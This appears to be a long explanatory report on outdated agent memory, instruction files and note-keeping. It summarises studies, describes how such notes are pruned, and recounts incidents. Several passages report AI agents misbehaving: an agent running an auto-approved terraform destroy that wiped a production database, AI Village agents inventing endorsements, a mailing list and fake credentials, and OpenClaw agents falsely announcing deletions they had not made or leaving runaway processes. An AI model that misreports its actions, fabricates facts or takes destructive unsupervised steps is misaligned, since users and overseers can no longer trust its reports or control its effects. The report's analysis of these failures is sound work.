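Xu and Wu attribute their results to how the instruction file and the existing code reach the model. Claude Code puts the instruction file in a user message, with an introduction that includes "you MUST follow them exactly as written". The model sees the code later, as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output, because an attacker might have planted text in a web page or document. The same training would lead a model to follow an outdated line in an instruction file even when the code contradicts it.

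This explanation correctly predicts that agents will follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that an instruction to prefer the code will change their behaviour. But an explicit instruction would probably have changed their behaviour whatever the reason for their original preference. A more decisive test would give agents the same outdated text once as an instruction and once as tool output. The forceful introduction is apparently not essential, since Codex has nothing like it and followed the file more often. Mohammadi and colleagues saw the same preference and left its cause open.

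The ranking of instructions also cannot explain why the models in *STALE* used the old fact instead of the new one. Both facts came from things the user had said, so neither ranked higher.

One possibility is that the old fact shows no sign of its age. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested this on four versions of Qwen3, the largest with 8 billion parameters, using prompts that contained a correct current value and a note with an outdated one. A plain outdated note misled only the smallest model. The researchers then varied the note's label, date, source and position in every combination. Dating the note later than the current value made the largest model follow it 56 percentage points more often. Removing the note's label had an effect of 32 points, and an official-sounding source added only 14.

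Dates and sources also helped when they were accurate. The largest model chose the correct value 41% of the time when neither value was marked, and 95% of the time when each had its source and date. The models were tiny by current standards and only read a fixed text, so they could not look anything up. Even so, false dates are a risk for any agent that rewrites its notes. If the shop's agent copies Monday's claim into a new file on Thursday, the claim gets Thursday's date although nobody has checked it since Monday. In Hu and Ramachandran's tests, dating the wrong value just one day later than the correct one was enough to mislead the larger models.

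The loaded questions in *STALE* suggest another cause. *STALE* examined attention in two Qwen models, meaning how strongly they drew on each part of the text. The models linked the question to both the old and the new remark, but linked the two remarks to each other only weakly. They may not compare the remarks until a question brings them together, so that a question built on the old fact favours the old remark. This is a correlation in two models and does not establish the cause.

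These explanations can all be partly right because they apply to different situations. An agent may follow an instruction file because the file has authority, or trust an undated memory because it sees no reason to doubt it. A careless question can make either problem worse.

Agents do not always follow their notes, however. In one set of tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memory supplied the correct, latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Making agents more suspicious of all their notes could therefore make them ignore correct ones more often.

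### What if the file is right and the code is behind?

An instruction file can contain a rule that the code does not follow yet. Brown (2026), in *Your Agent Trusts a Stale CLAUDE.md Over Your Code*, gives the example of a team halfway through replacing `print` with logging. The file correctly specifies logging, but most of the code still uses `print`. An agent given Xu and Wu's extra sentence would probably copy the old code and undo some of the team's work. Brown has a commercial interest in this argument, as co-founder of a company whose product records such decisions, but the argument is sound. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was outdated.

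The objection also affects how to read the 90.1%. The prompt did not say which source was newer, so an agent could reasonably have taken the file for a new policy. Claude Code usually followed the file in the new code, left the old code alone and reported the difference, roughly as a careful new employee would. Codex's typical rewrite, which changed nine working files and broke the tests, is much harder to defend.

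Xu and Wu distinguish between rules and descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and code that ignores it doesn't make it false. "We use `print` for progress messages" is a description that an agent can check. But people often write descriptions as commands. "Use `print` for progress messages" could be either, and the agent can't tell which from the wording.

For most notes about deployed systems, the objection is weaker. An agent can check the scheduler to find out whether it has an entry for the price report. But an agent can still mistake a description for a rule. Suppose a colleague moves the job to 04:00 because the supplier now sends its prices at 03:00. The agent reads "Nightly job runs at 02:00" in its notes, sees 04:00 on the server, and changes the job back to 02:00. It would be making the same mistake as Codex, but on a running service, and there might be no test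 to catch it.

### Do these results apply to notes the agent wrote itself?

Neither study of instruction files tested self-written notes. Xu and Wu turned off Claude Code's automatic memory so that only the instruction file could conflict with the code. The percentages from these studies should not be applied to an agent's own notes, for two reasons.

First, an agent's own notes reach the model in different ways. Claude Code's topic files, unlike its memory index, arrive as tool output. If models rank tool output below instructions, they should give a topic file no more weight than the code or the scheduler's list. None of these studies tested that prediction.

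Second, a memory file mixes statements that carry different authority. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that store information and act on it later. It counts a statement by the user as authorisation for an action, but not a statement by the assistant or the output of a tool. It compares memories that keep the source with memories that state the same thing without it. Leaving out the source makes it easier to make the mistake that Ward described, in which an agent's own choice is taken for the user's.

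Some evidence suggests that agents give their own notes a lot of weight. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents did small, harmless jobs, such as deleting an old to-do file, and asked the user for confirmation. The user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note about it. Later, the agents got simulated tasks in which a mistake would be serious, along with the note, the full transcript of the earlier conversation, or neither. In all eight comparisons, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, the note affected the rate of unsafe actions more than the transcript did. A transcript shows that the user was talking about a to-do file, which a short note may leave out. These notes were about permission, though, and a note about a server's address might not have the same effect.

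In *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), much older models, of the Llama 2 generation, also preferred model-generated text to retrieved documents when the two conflicted, and usually preferred their own text most. It is unclear whether current agents do the same. Several of the agents Woolford and Suzuki tested adopted a summary's false verdict, but some labelled an earlier finding as one that "now needs verification".

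A record's contents may matter more than its author. Xu and colleagues usually had agents gain experience by doing an earlier task themselves, but they also tried giving agents an earlier task that the researchers had written out. When the written task included a step that read back the stored result, agents with outdated experience succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 46% after doing their own earlier task. The agents copied that step, and 84% read back their first result, compared with 30% after their own task. Without the step, success fell to 58%. An experiment that gives agents a carefully written record can therefore make them look more cautious than they would be with their own, and tests that plant false memories, such as GitHub's, may have the same problem.

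## What do incident reports from real use show?

In the experiments, researchers decided what would go wrong and then watched the agents. In ordinary use nobody is watching, and the evidence is usually an account written afterwards, often by the person who lost something. Such accounts can show the harm a wrong record does to real systems and people.

Of the two most serious incidents below, one began with a file that a conventional program maintains and the other with a company wiki. No agent had written either record for itself. Agents' own records played a part in the later incidents, which did less damage.

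### How DataTalks.Club lost its database

DataTalks.Club runs online courses in data engineering and related subjects. On 26 February 2026, a Claude Code agent used a program called Terraform to delete the platform that held two and a half years of its students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026) gives the owner's account.

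Terraform creates and deletes servers, databases and networks at a cloud provider, in this case Amazon Web Services (AWS). The user writes configuration files that describe what should exist, and Terraform changes the cloud account to match. To do this, it needs a state file, which records which real database or server belongs to each entry in the configuration. HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, explains in *Purpose of Terraform State* that inspecting the real resources on every run instead would be impossible in some cases and very complicated in the rest.

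The contents of the state file therefore largely determine what Terraform does. Suppose the configuration includes a database that really exists:

| Is the database in the state file? | Effect of `terraform apply` | Effect of `terraform destroy` |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Keeps it, with any changes the configuration requires | Deletes it |
| No | Tries to create another one | Leaves it alone |

According to HashiCorp's *State*, Terraform updates its record, the state file, from the real infrastructure before any operation. This update covers only the resources already in the file, so it can reveal that a listed database has disappeared, but it does not search the account for databases missing from the file.

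By default, the state file sits on the user's own computer. Grigorev had recently changed computers and wrongly assumed that the file was stored online. The evening went like this:

1. At about 10 p.m., Grigorev began deploying a new website through the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform. The agent had advised keeping the two apart, but sharing would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
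2. Without a state file, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as absent and began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it, but some duplicates already existed.
3. The agent identified the duplicates with AWS's own command-line tool and started deleting them. Meanwhile, Grigorev fetched an archive with the old state file from the other computer, so that the agent could compare the duplicates with the real system.
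4. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the current one. Grigorev did not notice.
5. When the agent could not finish the deletions its first way, it proposed `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. This seemed logical to Grigorev, who let it run.
6. At about 11 p.m., Grigorev found the course platform offline. The database, the network, the load balancers and the automatic backups were all gone.

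Grigorev had supplied the old file to help the agent tell what to keep, but Terraform used the file as the list of what to delete.

The mistake was to believe that the current state file covered only the duplicates. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* (2026) calls this file outdated, but its age was hardly the problem, since it evidently described the course platform well enough for one command to remove it. Every local state file is named `terraform.tfstate` by default, so one can replace another without the filename changing. In the terms used earlier, this is closer to a name collision than to a stale note.

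`terraform destroy` normally lists everything it is about to delete and waits for confirmation, but this command ran with automatic approval. Reading the list would have exposed the error. An hour earlier, Grigorev had noticed from a similar list that the state file was missing.

Grigorev accepts the blame for letting an agent run Terraform commands unsupervised, relying on backups without fully testing whether they could be restored, and leaving the database so easy to delete. AWS's support staff found a copy of the database that did not appear in Grigorev's account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Without that copy, the data from older courses would have been lost permanently. Grigorev now keeps the state file in shared online storage, reads every plan and runs the commands personally.

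### Amazon's outdated wiki

Amazon's retail website had four serious outages in one week in March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), a Fortune article that draws on Financial Times reporting. During one six-hour outage, shoppers could not check out or see their account details or product prices. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that an outage on 2 March produced about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders.

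In a public statement, Amazon attributed one of the recent incidents to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice "that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon's staff, rather than an AI agent, presumably wrote the wiki. Amazon did not disclose the advice, the correct procedure or which outage resulted, so the lost orders cannot be attributed to the wiki. It is also unclear whether the wiki contained the wrong instruction or the tool drew a wrong conclusion from it.

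An old wiki page often has signs of its age, such as the date of its last edit or the name of a program nobody uses any more. Advice drawn from the page may omit those signs. If the tool had shown the engineer the page and its date alongside the advice, the engineer would have had a reason to ask a colleague first.

The press gave AI a larger role in the wider run of outages. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, in the Financial Times, quoted a briefing note for an internal meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, and listed new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and the reference to AI-assisted changes had been removed before the meeting.

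Amazon replied that only one of the incidents under review involved AI tools, that the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI", and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. It also disputed the headline of Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), denying that it had introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

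Much of this can be true at once. An engineer who types in a change on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. Amazon's count covers the few outages it reviewed that week, while the pattern in the briefing note went back to the third quarter of 2025. But "unrelated to AI" is an overstatement for an incident in which the bad advice came from an AI tool. Amazon seems to mean that its systems should have limited the effects of one engineer's error, whatever caused it.

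Neither the state file nor the wiki was an agent's own note, so the two incidents are not evidence of how often agents' notes are wrong or how much agents trust them. They do show how much damage a wrong record can do once somebody acts on it. Terraform worked as designed, and the size of the loss depended on what one command could reach, not on how inaccurate the record was. In both cases a person could have stopped the action but did not, because the wrong record made it look reasonable. If the shop's agent kept a list of test databases that were safe to delete, and the real price database was added by mistake, the result could be similar.

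### A scratchpad with both versions

The AI Village, where Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly came to doubt that it had sent a reply, offers better evidence about agents' own records because its operators can read what the agents remember. Shaastra's *how ai agents societies evolve* explains that after each session an agent summarises what happened and adds the summary to its own text document.

Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes what the agents did when their goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool that checked whether people qualified for benefits, and the Claude models promoted it by email to charities. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered, and it turned the tool down in separate replies to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

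Opus 4.1 understood that the charity, Heifer, had declined the tool. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed Heifer had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and that this counted as "social proof". Opus 4.1's scratchpad, the memory document that goes into all its prompts, then had one entry recording the rejection and another recording the social proof.

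Over dozens of emails, Opus 4.1 followed the flattering entry and exaggerated it, eventually describing the tool as one that Heifer had validated and was "deploying globally". Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted it. Opus 4.1 could have found the error just by comparing two entries in its own notes or rereading the charity's email.

The harm was limited, largely because the agents had invented most of the email addresses. Across this campaign and a later one for a puzzle game, the Claude models tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, most of which contained false statements, but only a few dozen reached anyone. The operators have since told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

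Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the models' reasoning and suggests "doublethink", meaning that Opus 4.1 held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. That fits the finding in *STALE* that two models linked conflicting remarks only weakly to each other. But the puzzle-game emails suggest that the scratchpad may not have mattered much. Sonnet 4.5 had made no misleading claim before them, and most of the Claude models still began to make things up after five or ten messages. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers already used the game as a warm-up, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials. The agents might well have exaggerated Heifer's reply even if their notes had been accurate.

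The role of memory is clearer with another Village agent, OpenAI's o3. When o3 lacked information, it made up a plausible placeholder, such as a name and password for a Twitter account it had not managed to create, and saved it to its memory. Tekofsky suspected that later compression of the memory would drop the fact that the details were invented. She checked and found that o3 often created placeholder data and then forgot it was fake, which none of the other agents did. This resembles the way summaries can drop the hedge from a guess, though o3 had invented the details rather than guessed them.

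### The mailing list that never existed

Four agents lost several days because o3 made up a mailing list. In the spring of 2025, the Village's agents were organising a public event in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written. *Season 2 Recap*, by AI Digest, the organisation behind the Village, reports that o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people. When o3 told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list, Sonnet took this as an instruction to create it and made an empty file called `RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93`.

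All four agents then tried for four days, at two hours a day, to recover the list. Several people told them repeatedly that it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 finally tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and produced a list of the agents themselves and the help desk.

AI Digest explains that the false claim entered the agents' notes because the other agents tended to take o3's statements at face value and write them to memory. Each agent could then find the claim in its own records and in other agents' messages, although every copy came from a single invention. Sonnet's empty file made things worse, because an agent that found it could easily conclude that a real list had lost its contents.

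The agents believed that some responses to their sign-up form had been lost. In a message preserved on AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, the operator told them that none had been. According to the operator, one agent had hallucinated the loss "and then you all recorded it to your memory".

The sign-up form was the authoritative record of who was coming. According to a summary on the same page, written by a language model and carrying a warning about inaccuracies, the agents believed two days before the event that nobody had confirmed. Then Opus 4 opened the form and found eight real sign-ups. In the end, 23 people came.

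The agents searched for the mailing list repeatedly without discovering the error, because they took each failed search as a sign that the list was hard to find. A check of this kind can correct a note only if the agent decides beforehand what result would show the note to be wrong. An empty scheduler would be enough to disprove the note about the shop's nightly job. A file might be anywhere in an online drive, so the agent needs another test, such as asking who compiled the list and from what.

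According to EduHeal Foundation's *Bot on earth?*, Binksmith, the head of the Village, thinks inventing the list was peculiar to o3 and has not seen similar behavior in newer models. That is some reassurance about how the list arose, but not about how the other agents copied the claim into their notes, since an agent can copy a false claim without being prone to inventing one.

### Agents that reported changes they had not made

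Mistaken notes can also begin with an agent's false belief about what it has just done to a system. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports several such beliefs, observed in February 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the assistant program from the Docker case, and had their own virtual machines, email accounts, memory files and access to a chat server. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

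| The agent's announcement | Actual state | Where the difference was visible |
|---|---|---|
| It had deleted an email containing a secret | The email was still in the mailbox | The email provider's website |
| "The record is gone" (about a researcher's name) | The name was gone from the memory files but still in the session's context | Another conversation, in which the agent admitted knowing the researcher |
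| "Setup Complete" (for a short monitoring task) | Two background scripts were running with no condition for stopping | The machine's list of running programs |
| It would refuse a certain person's file requests in future | Its memory files had no entry about this | The memory files |

In the email case, a researcher entrusted a fictional password to an agent called Ash, which someone else owned, and then asked Ash to delete the message containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After some pressure and two confirmations from the researcher, it reset its whole email setup and said the secret was gone. But the reset affected only the software on Ash's own machine. The owner could still see the message in the mailbox on the provider's website, and later had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

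The reset also cut Ash off from its mailbox, where it could most easily have discovered the mistake. When the owner asked the next day for a public summary of the previous day, Ash posted that "Nuclear options work". This put the false conclusion in a written account that Ash or anyone else could later read as fact.

The announcements were chat messages, not notes. But an agent that believes it has deleted something will probably record the deletion in its notes too, and OpenClaw prompts its agents to save important information just before it compresses their context. Shapira and colleagues warn that an agent that misreports its actions creates "a false record of system state", which people and other agents may then rely on.

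The agent Ash had in effect forgotten about the monitoring scripts it deployed. A researcher had asked it to monitor a file. Ash started two programs that would run forever, reported success and moved on. When asked what would happen with ten such files, it correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to track down and stop. But it left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version.

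Mira, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, promised to refuse file requests after another agent warned it about a researcher's probing. Mira called this a "lesson learned". Shapira and colleagues found no lasting entry in its memory files and could not tell whether Mira would act on the lesson later. If its owner had read the chat, they would reasonably have expected Mira to keep its promise.

In another case, an agent called Flux read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, saw its own user ID on them, and concluded that a second copy of itself was running and had written them. It began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy. Ash worked out what was happening but did not intervene, and Flux recovered after about six minutes.

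### What do these reports leave out?

These incidents do not show how often notes mislead agents, because nobody writes up the sessions in which agents relied on their notes and nothing went wrong. Shapira and colleagues say they were not trying to estimate how often failures occur. Their testers were looking for failures, the agents had wider permissions than OpenClaw's security advice allows, and the study does not list every failed attack. Tekofsky is unsure whether the contradictory scratchpad is part of a common pattern.

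Counting published reports would not help much, because several can describe the same incident. The AI Incident Database's entry on DataTalks.Club is based on two articles, one of them by Grigorev himself. Fortune and Ars Technica both got the contents of Amazon's briefing note from the Financial Times. A reader could easily think these reports cover half a dozen incidents rather than two.

It is also hard to tell from a report whether the record caused the error. An investigator would need the note as it stood at the time, the sessions in which it was written and used, and ideally a second run without the note. Such evidence is easily lost. In the DataTalks.Club case, the agent overwrote one state file with another, and Grigorev pieced together what had happened only afterwards. Amazon has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge how much the wiki contributed. It plans to spend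 $200 billion this year, much of it on AI infrastructure, so it has an interest in how the public sees AI's part in its outages.

The errors that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. The mistakes over the Docker container and the paused jobs did come from agents' own notes, but they did little harm, and we know of them only because somebody chose to blog about them. Amazon explained the wiki error after a newspaper obtained internal documents. Companies that catch a similar mistake early have little reason to mention it.

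Above all, an incident is reported only if somebody notices that something is wrong. A missing database takes a website offline within minutes, but if the shop's report used old supplier prices, the resulting loss would look like a slightly bad month.

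## How should notes be written and pruned so that fewer are wrong?

Many false notes do damage without anyone noticing, so it helps to write fewer of them. Some practices apply when the agent first writes a note, and others when a new fact arrives or somebody tidies the files.

### One bad note, rewritten

On Monday the shop's agent wrote, "Price report is live. Nightly job runs at 02:00." Without knowing anything more, it could have written this instead:

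> **`web1:/srv/shop/price-report`** (the price report; the job called `report` on `warehouse1` is the stock count)
> - Observed 2 March: I ran the program by hand, and it produced a correct report.
> - Planned 2 March: The program is meant to run at 02:00 every night. The schedule file is in the repository, but nobody has looked at the scheduler yet.
> - `crontab -l` on `web1` shows the current run time.

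The command in the last line lists the jobs in the server's scheduler. An agent that read this note on Thursday would have known that nobody had checked the scheduler and how to check it.

| Practice | In the rewritten note | Error it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Give every system a unique identifier | The server's name and the full path | Facts about the stock count end up attached to the price report |
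| Mark each claim as planned, observed or superseded | "Planned" | A plan or a guess turns into a fact |
| Date each claim | "2 March" | An old claim looks as fresh as a new one |
| Record where to read a value, not the value | `crontab -l` on `web1` | The value changes and the note does not |
| Update every copy after a change | One entry, to which other files can link | An old copy outlives the correction |

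A note that somebody planned on 2 March to run the nightly job at 02:00 stays true whatever happens on the server, while "Nightly job runs at 02:00" becomes false when the job moves. The date should be when the observation was made, and it should stay the same when the agent copies the note into another file. A note marked "observed" should also describe what the agent saw, because an agent can sincerely report a deletion that never happened.

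A note that points to where a value is stored is safer than one that copies the value. *Field notes* (klava-ru, 2026) gives an example from an agent that has run for six months. Its operator regularly sent it measurements, which went into data files, but the agent also kept the latest one in its notes so it could comment on the trend immediately. When a correction reached the file but not the notes, the agent reported a change that had never happened. It now works out every comparison from the files.

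With a pointer, the agent has to look the fact up each time, and the pointer can go out of date too. But a command that names a missing server usually fails with an error, whereas an outdated run time in a note looks normal. Notes should still record reasons that can't be looked up. The scheduler can show that the job runs at 04:00, but not that somebody moved it because the supplier now sends its prices at 03:00.

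Adding a correction may not be enough if copies of the old claim remain. *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026), a report from the Japanese calligraphy business with a dozen agents, describes a case in which the corrected fact appeared in three places and an agent still followed one old status line. The business now deletes every copy of a refuted claim in the same edit that adds the correction. It also had models classify about 1,900 failures that somebody had caught in its transcripts. The necessary rule or fact was missing from the agent's context in under 3% of them, so another note would seldom have supplied anything the agent lacked.

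That finding gives reason to doubt the practices in the table, because an agent can be given a rule about writing notes and not apply it. The business counted 19 occasions when its team worked out something it already knew. A person caught 14 of them, automatic checks caught five, and the written rules against such repetition caught none. The business later added that it had found these cases by searching for the person's corrections, so the count could not include cases where a rule had prevented the repetition.

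The program that saves notes could enforce some of these practices by rejecting any entry that lacks an identifier, a date or a status, though this check would not catch incorrect values in those fields.

### What happens to the old value?

Suppose the agent installs the nightly job on Thursday, 5 March. A colleague moves it to 04:00 on 5 May, and the agent learns of this on 12 May. A structured memory, which stores facts as separate entries and not as running text, can handle the new time in several ways:

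| Method | What the memory then contains | When does the job run now? | When did it run in April? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appending | 02:00 and 04:00 | The agent has to work out which is newer | The same problem |
| Overwriting | 04:00 | 04:00 | No answer |
| Validity dates | 02:00 until 5 May, 04:00 since | 04:00 | 02:00 |

According to melodykoh, the memory product Mem0 has moved towards adding new entries while keeping the old ones, whereas in Letta a new value replaces the old one. Overwriting keeps the memory tidy, but if the new value is wrong, the correct one is lost. If Claude Opus 4.5's false "correction" in the AI Village had been an overwrite, it would have erased a true record.

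Zep, a commercial memory service, stores each fact as a link between two things, with up to four timestamps (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, *Zep*, 2025). Two timestamps, t_valid and t_invalid, record when the fact became true and when it stopped being true. The other two record when Zep added the fact and when it retired it. When a new fact arrives, a language model compares it with related stored facts. If the new fact contradicts an old one for the same period, Zep sets the old fact's t_invalid to the new fact's t_valid, much like the update rule that Deng and Sinchaisri studied.

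For the nightly job, the result would look like this:

| Fact | Became true | Stopped being true | Added to memory | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs at 02:00 | 5 March | 5 May | 5 March | 12 May |
| Runs at 04:00 | 5 May | – | 12 May | – |

With both pairs of dates, somebody investigating a fault can see that the memory was wrong from 5 to 12 May. The agent could not have seen this at the time. On 8 May, for example, nobody had yet recorded an end date for the old fact, so it looked the same as a fact that was still true.

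Zep can also give a claim too recent a date. The model is instructed to date a fact stated in the present tense to the day of the message, and Zep gives priority to newer information when two facts conflict. If somebody wrote a message on 20 May repeating "the job runs at 02:00" from an outdated document, Zep could date the claim 20 May and mark the correct time as no longer valid.

Validity dates have had mixed results in tests. Rasmussen and colleagues, who work for the company that sells Zep, tested Zep on LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed. Compared with giving the model the whole conversation, Zep raised GPT-4o's score from 78.2% to 83.3% but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 76.9% to 74.4%. LongMemEval has 78 such questions, according to *MoM* (2026), so GPT-4o answered four more correctly and GPT-4o-mini two fewer.

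A small model may need explicit labels showing which fact is current. *A-TMA* (Shi, Tang and Tung, 2026) added labels such as "current memory" and "historical memory" to the facts that Zep supplied. Accuracy on questions about conflicting facts rose from 48% to 72%, while accuracy on the other questions fell from 56.8% to 55%. A-TMA also changed which facts reached the model, so the labels may not account for the whole gain. The answering model had only 3 billion parameters, and a current frontier model might need only the dates.

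How well a memory system handles a changed fact also depends heavily on how plainly the change is stated. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 memory systems on LongMemEval's questions about changed facts, counting an answer as correct only if it contained the expected words. Zep scored highest, at 44.4%, while a model given the whole history scored 20% and Mem0 scored 15.6%. (The scores are all multiples of 1/45, so the test probably had only 45 questions.) But on *STALE*, where the later remark never openly contradicts the earlier one, Zep scored 6%, below the 8.7% that the same model scored without it. Validity dates are a good way to store a change once the system has detected it, but they do little to help the system detect it.

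### Deciding what a new fact changes

*STALE* also introduces a prototype, CUPMem, meant to detect such changes when it stores new information, before anybody asks a question. It was designed for facts about a person's life, but the shop can illustrate how it works. Suppose the agent learns during a session that the price database has moved from `web1` to a new server, `db2`.

1. CUPMem extracts the change from the session.
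2. It collects the existing entries that the change might affect. These include entries on related subjects, such as backups, as well as the one with the database's address.
3. A language model gives each entry one of four verdicts: keep, stale, replace or unknown.
4. When a question comes, the agent relies only on the active entries. It treats stale ones as history, and it does not fall back on an old value if the current one is unknown.

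| Existing entry | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The price database is on `web1` | Replace with `db2` |
| The database and the report program share a server | Stale |
| The nightly backup copies the database from `web1` | Unknown |
| The report lists prices in euros | Keep |

The "unknown" verdict is especially useful when the old answer is no longer safe to rely on and the new one hasn't been found. For example, nobody has mentioned the backup, which may still be copying the old database every night. A memory that can only keep or replace an entry cannot record that uncertainty.

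CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score on *STALE* from 8.7% to 68%. The gain was largest on loaded questions, which take the old fact for granted. GPT-4o-mini alone got none of these right, but with CUPMem it got 78% right when both remarks concerned the same thing and 75% when the effect was indirect. On practical questions it got only 32% and 43% with CUPMem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better just by reading the conversation.

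CUPMem cost about $0.37 per test case, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. It can also store only the kinds of fact on a fixed list. A version for deployed systems would need a different list, covering which programs depend on which servers, and nobody has shown that the gain would carry over.

Other designs are more cautious about retiring an entry. In *MEMOIR* (2026), an entry can be retired only if a newer one is very similar in meaning and a simple detector finds signs of contradiction. Three differently worded prompts then vote on whether the new entry replaces the old one. This protects good entries from hasty deletion, but it would probably never compare the note about the database's move with the note about the backup.

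All these methods depend on a second record. If a colleague moves the nightly job and tells nobody, there is no new record to append, to judge or to overwrite the old one with. *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (2026), the closest test to software so far, uses real bug fixes from GitHub to check whether a memory keeps the current value after a fix changes a fact. Bug fixes are closer to an agent's work than a user's commute is, but every fix in version control is itself a record of the change. A change made directly on a server may leave no record for the memory to read.

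An agent can prepare for some silent changes by writing down when a note should expire. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 530 questions, distinguishes facts that a newer fact has replaced from facts that have expired, which can happen without any new information contradicting them. If the shop's note about its supplier had read "price feed is down, use last week's file, try the feed again on Friday", the agent would not have kept using the old file indefinitely. For most notes the date would be a guess, but guessing too early only leads to an unnecessary check.

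### A business that emptied its agents' notes

The calligraphy business chose to keep less in its notes in the first place. Each of its agents read a session file at the start of every session and added to it at the end. *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* reports that nine of the agents had files of 9 to 122 KB. By comparison, Claude Code loads at most 25 KB of its memory index. The business's first scan missed the largest file, which was in an unusual folder.

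Telling its agents to write briefly had no effect. The business thinks this is because a model imitates what it reads, so an agent that starts the day with a 300-line journal adds another entry in the same style. For three agents, it therefore replaced the journal with a 2 to 3 KB stub with instructions to fetch current information from version control, past transcripts and live settings.

The old contents were hard to get rid of. During the session in which the business emptied one file, the agent repeated an outdated line from it three times, and each time only checking the real source corrected the error. Another agent's session file shrank to 2 KB, but its status file, which the agent also loaded at every start, had grown to 66 KB and referred to 144 past sessions. The business concluded that every file an agent loads at the start needs a rule for what to remove from it.

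Deletion also caused problems. Some session files contained lasting lessons that nobody had saved elsewhere, and emptying such a file removes them from every later session without an error message. The business now moves these lessons into permanent instructions before emptying the file. It created a temporary section for lessons awaiting the move. In one agent's file, 14 accumulated there, so a program now displays the number waiting at every start. New sessions also lacked information about where the work stood, so a program now works that out each time.

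This study measured the size of the files, not the harm they did. A 122 KB file has more room for false statements than a 2 KB one, but the business did not count the false statements or compare the agents' work before and after the deletions. Deleting so much was also less risky for the business because version control keeps every earlier version and the transcripts are searchable. It would be much riskier for an agent whose notes are the only record.

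### Having a model tidy up

A model can also prune the notes. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, has a feature for this called "dreaming", which corrected Claude's false note in *Pokémon Red*. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced dreaming in May as a research preview, and it is still in preview.

Anthropic's developer documentation, *Dreams*, describes how a model can clean up an agent's notes. A developer supplies one memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. Over minutes or hours, the model produces a new store, with duplicates merged and "stale or contradicted entries replaced with the latest value". The original store is unchanged, so a person can compare the two and discard the new one. Developers can also let the changes take effect without a review. They can give the model general guidance, such as telling it to focus on coding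 style, but an instruction to change one particular sentence usually has no effect.

The documentation describes the model as verifying the store, but the live server is not among the inputs. The model can check a note only against the transcripts, so the fate of "Nightly job runs at 02:00" depends on what they contain:

| What the transcripts contain | What dreaming can do with the note |
|---|---|
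| The agent moved the job to 04:00 and forgot to update the note | Replace it |
| The agent listed the scheduler for some other reason, and the list includes 04:00 | Replace it, if the model spots the difference |
| Nothing, because a colleague moved the job | Keep it |

As melodykoh points out, an outdated note still looks current if nothing on record contradicts it, so it is kept when notes are pruned. It may even look more reliable afterwards, because the store has just been checked.

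Anthropic reports that Harvey, a company that uses Anthropic's agents for legal work, saw completion rates rise about sixfold with dreaming in its own tests. Harvey's agents had remembered things like workarounds for certain file types. The rise in completion rates doesn't show how many outdated entries dreaming finds.

A clean-up can also go wrong by merging or removing too much. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a similar process, also called dreaming, in which the model follows a rule for doubtful cases. If it is unsure whether two entries describe the same thing, or which came first, it prefers to add a link or make a non-destructive update rather than archive an entry. That is clearly the better choice when two jobs are both called `report`.

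### Keeping little or curating much?

Repeatedly rewriting good notes can make them worse. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 abstract puzzles that it could solve every time without any memory. As the model repeatedly condensed its experience into notes and used them, its accuracy fell sharply. In a simulated online shop, condensed notes became less useful as they accumulated, while complete records of earlier attempts stayed useful. The rewriting had dropped useful details and introduced false rules.

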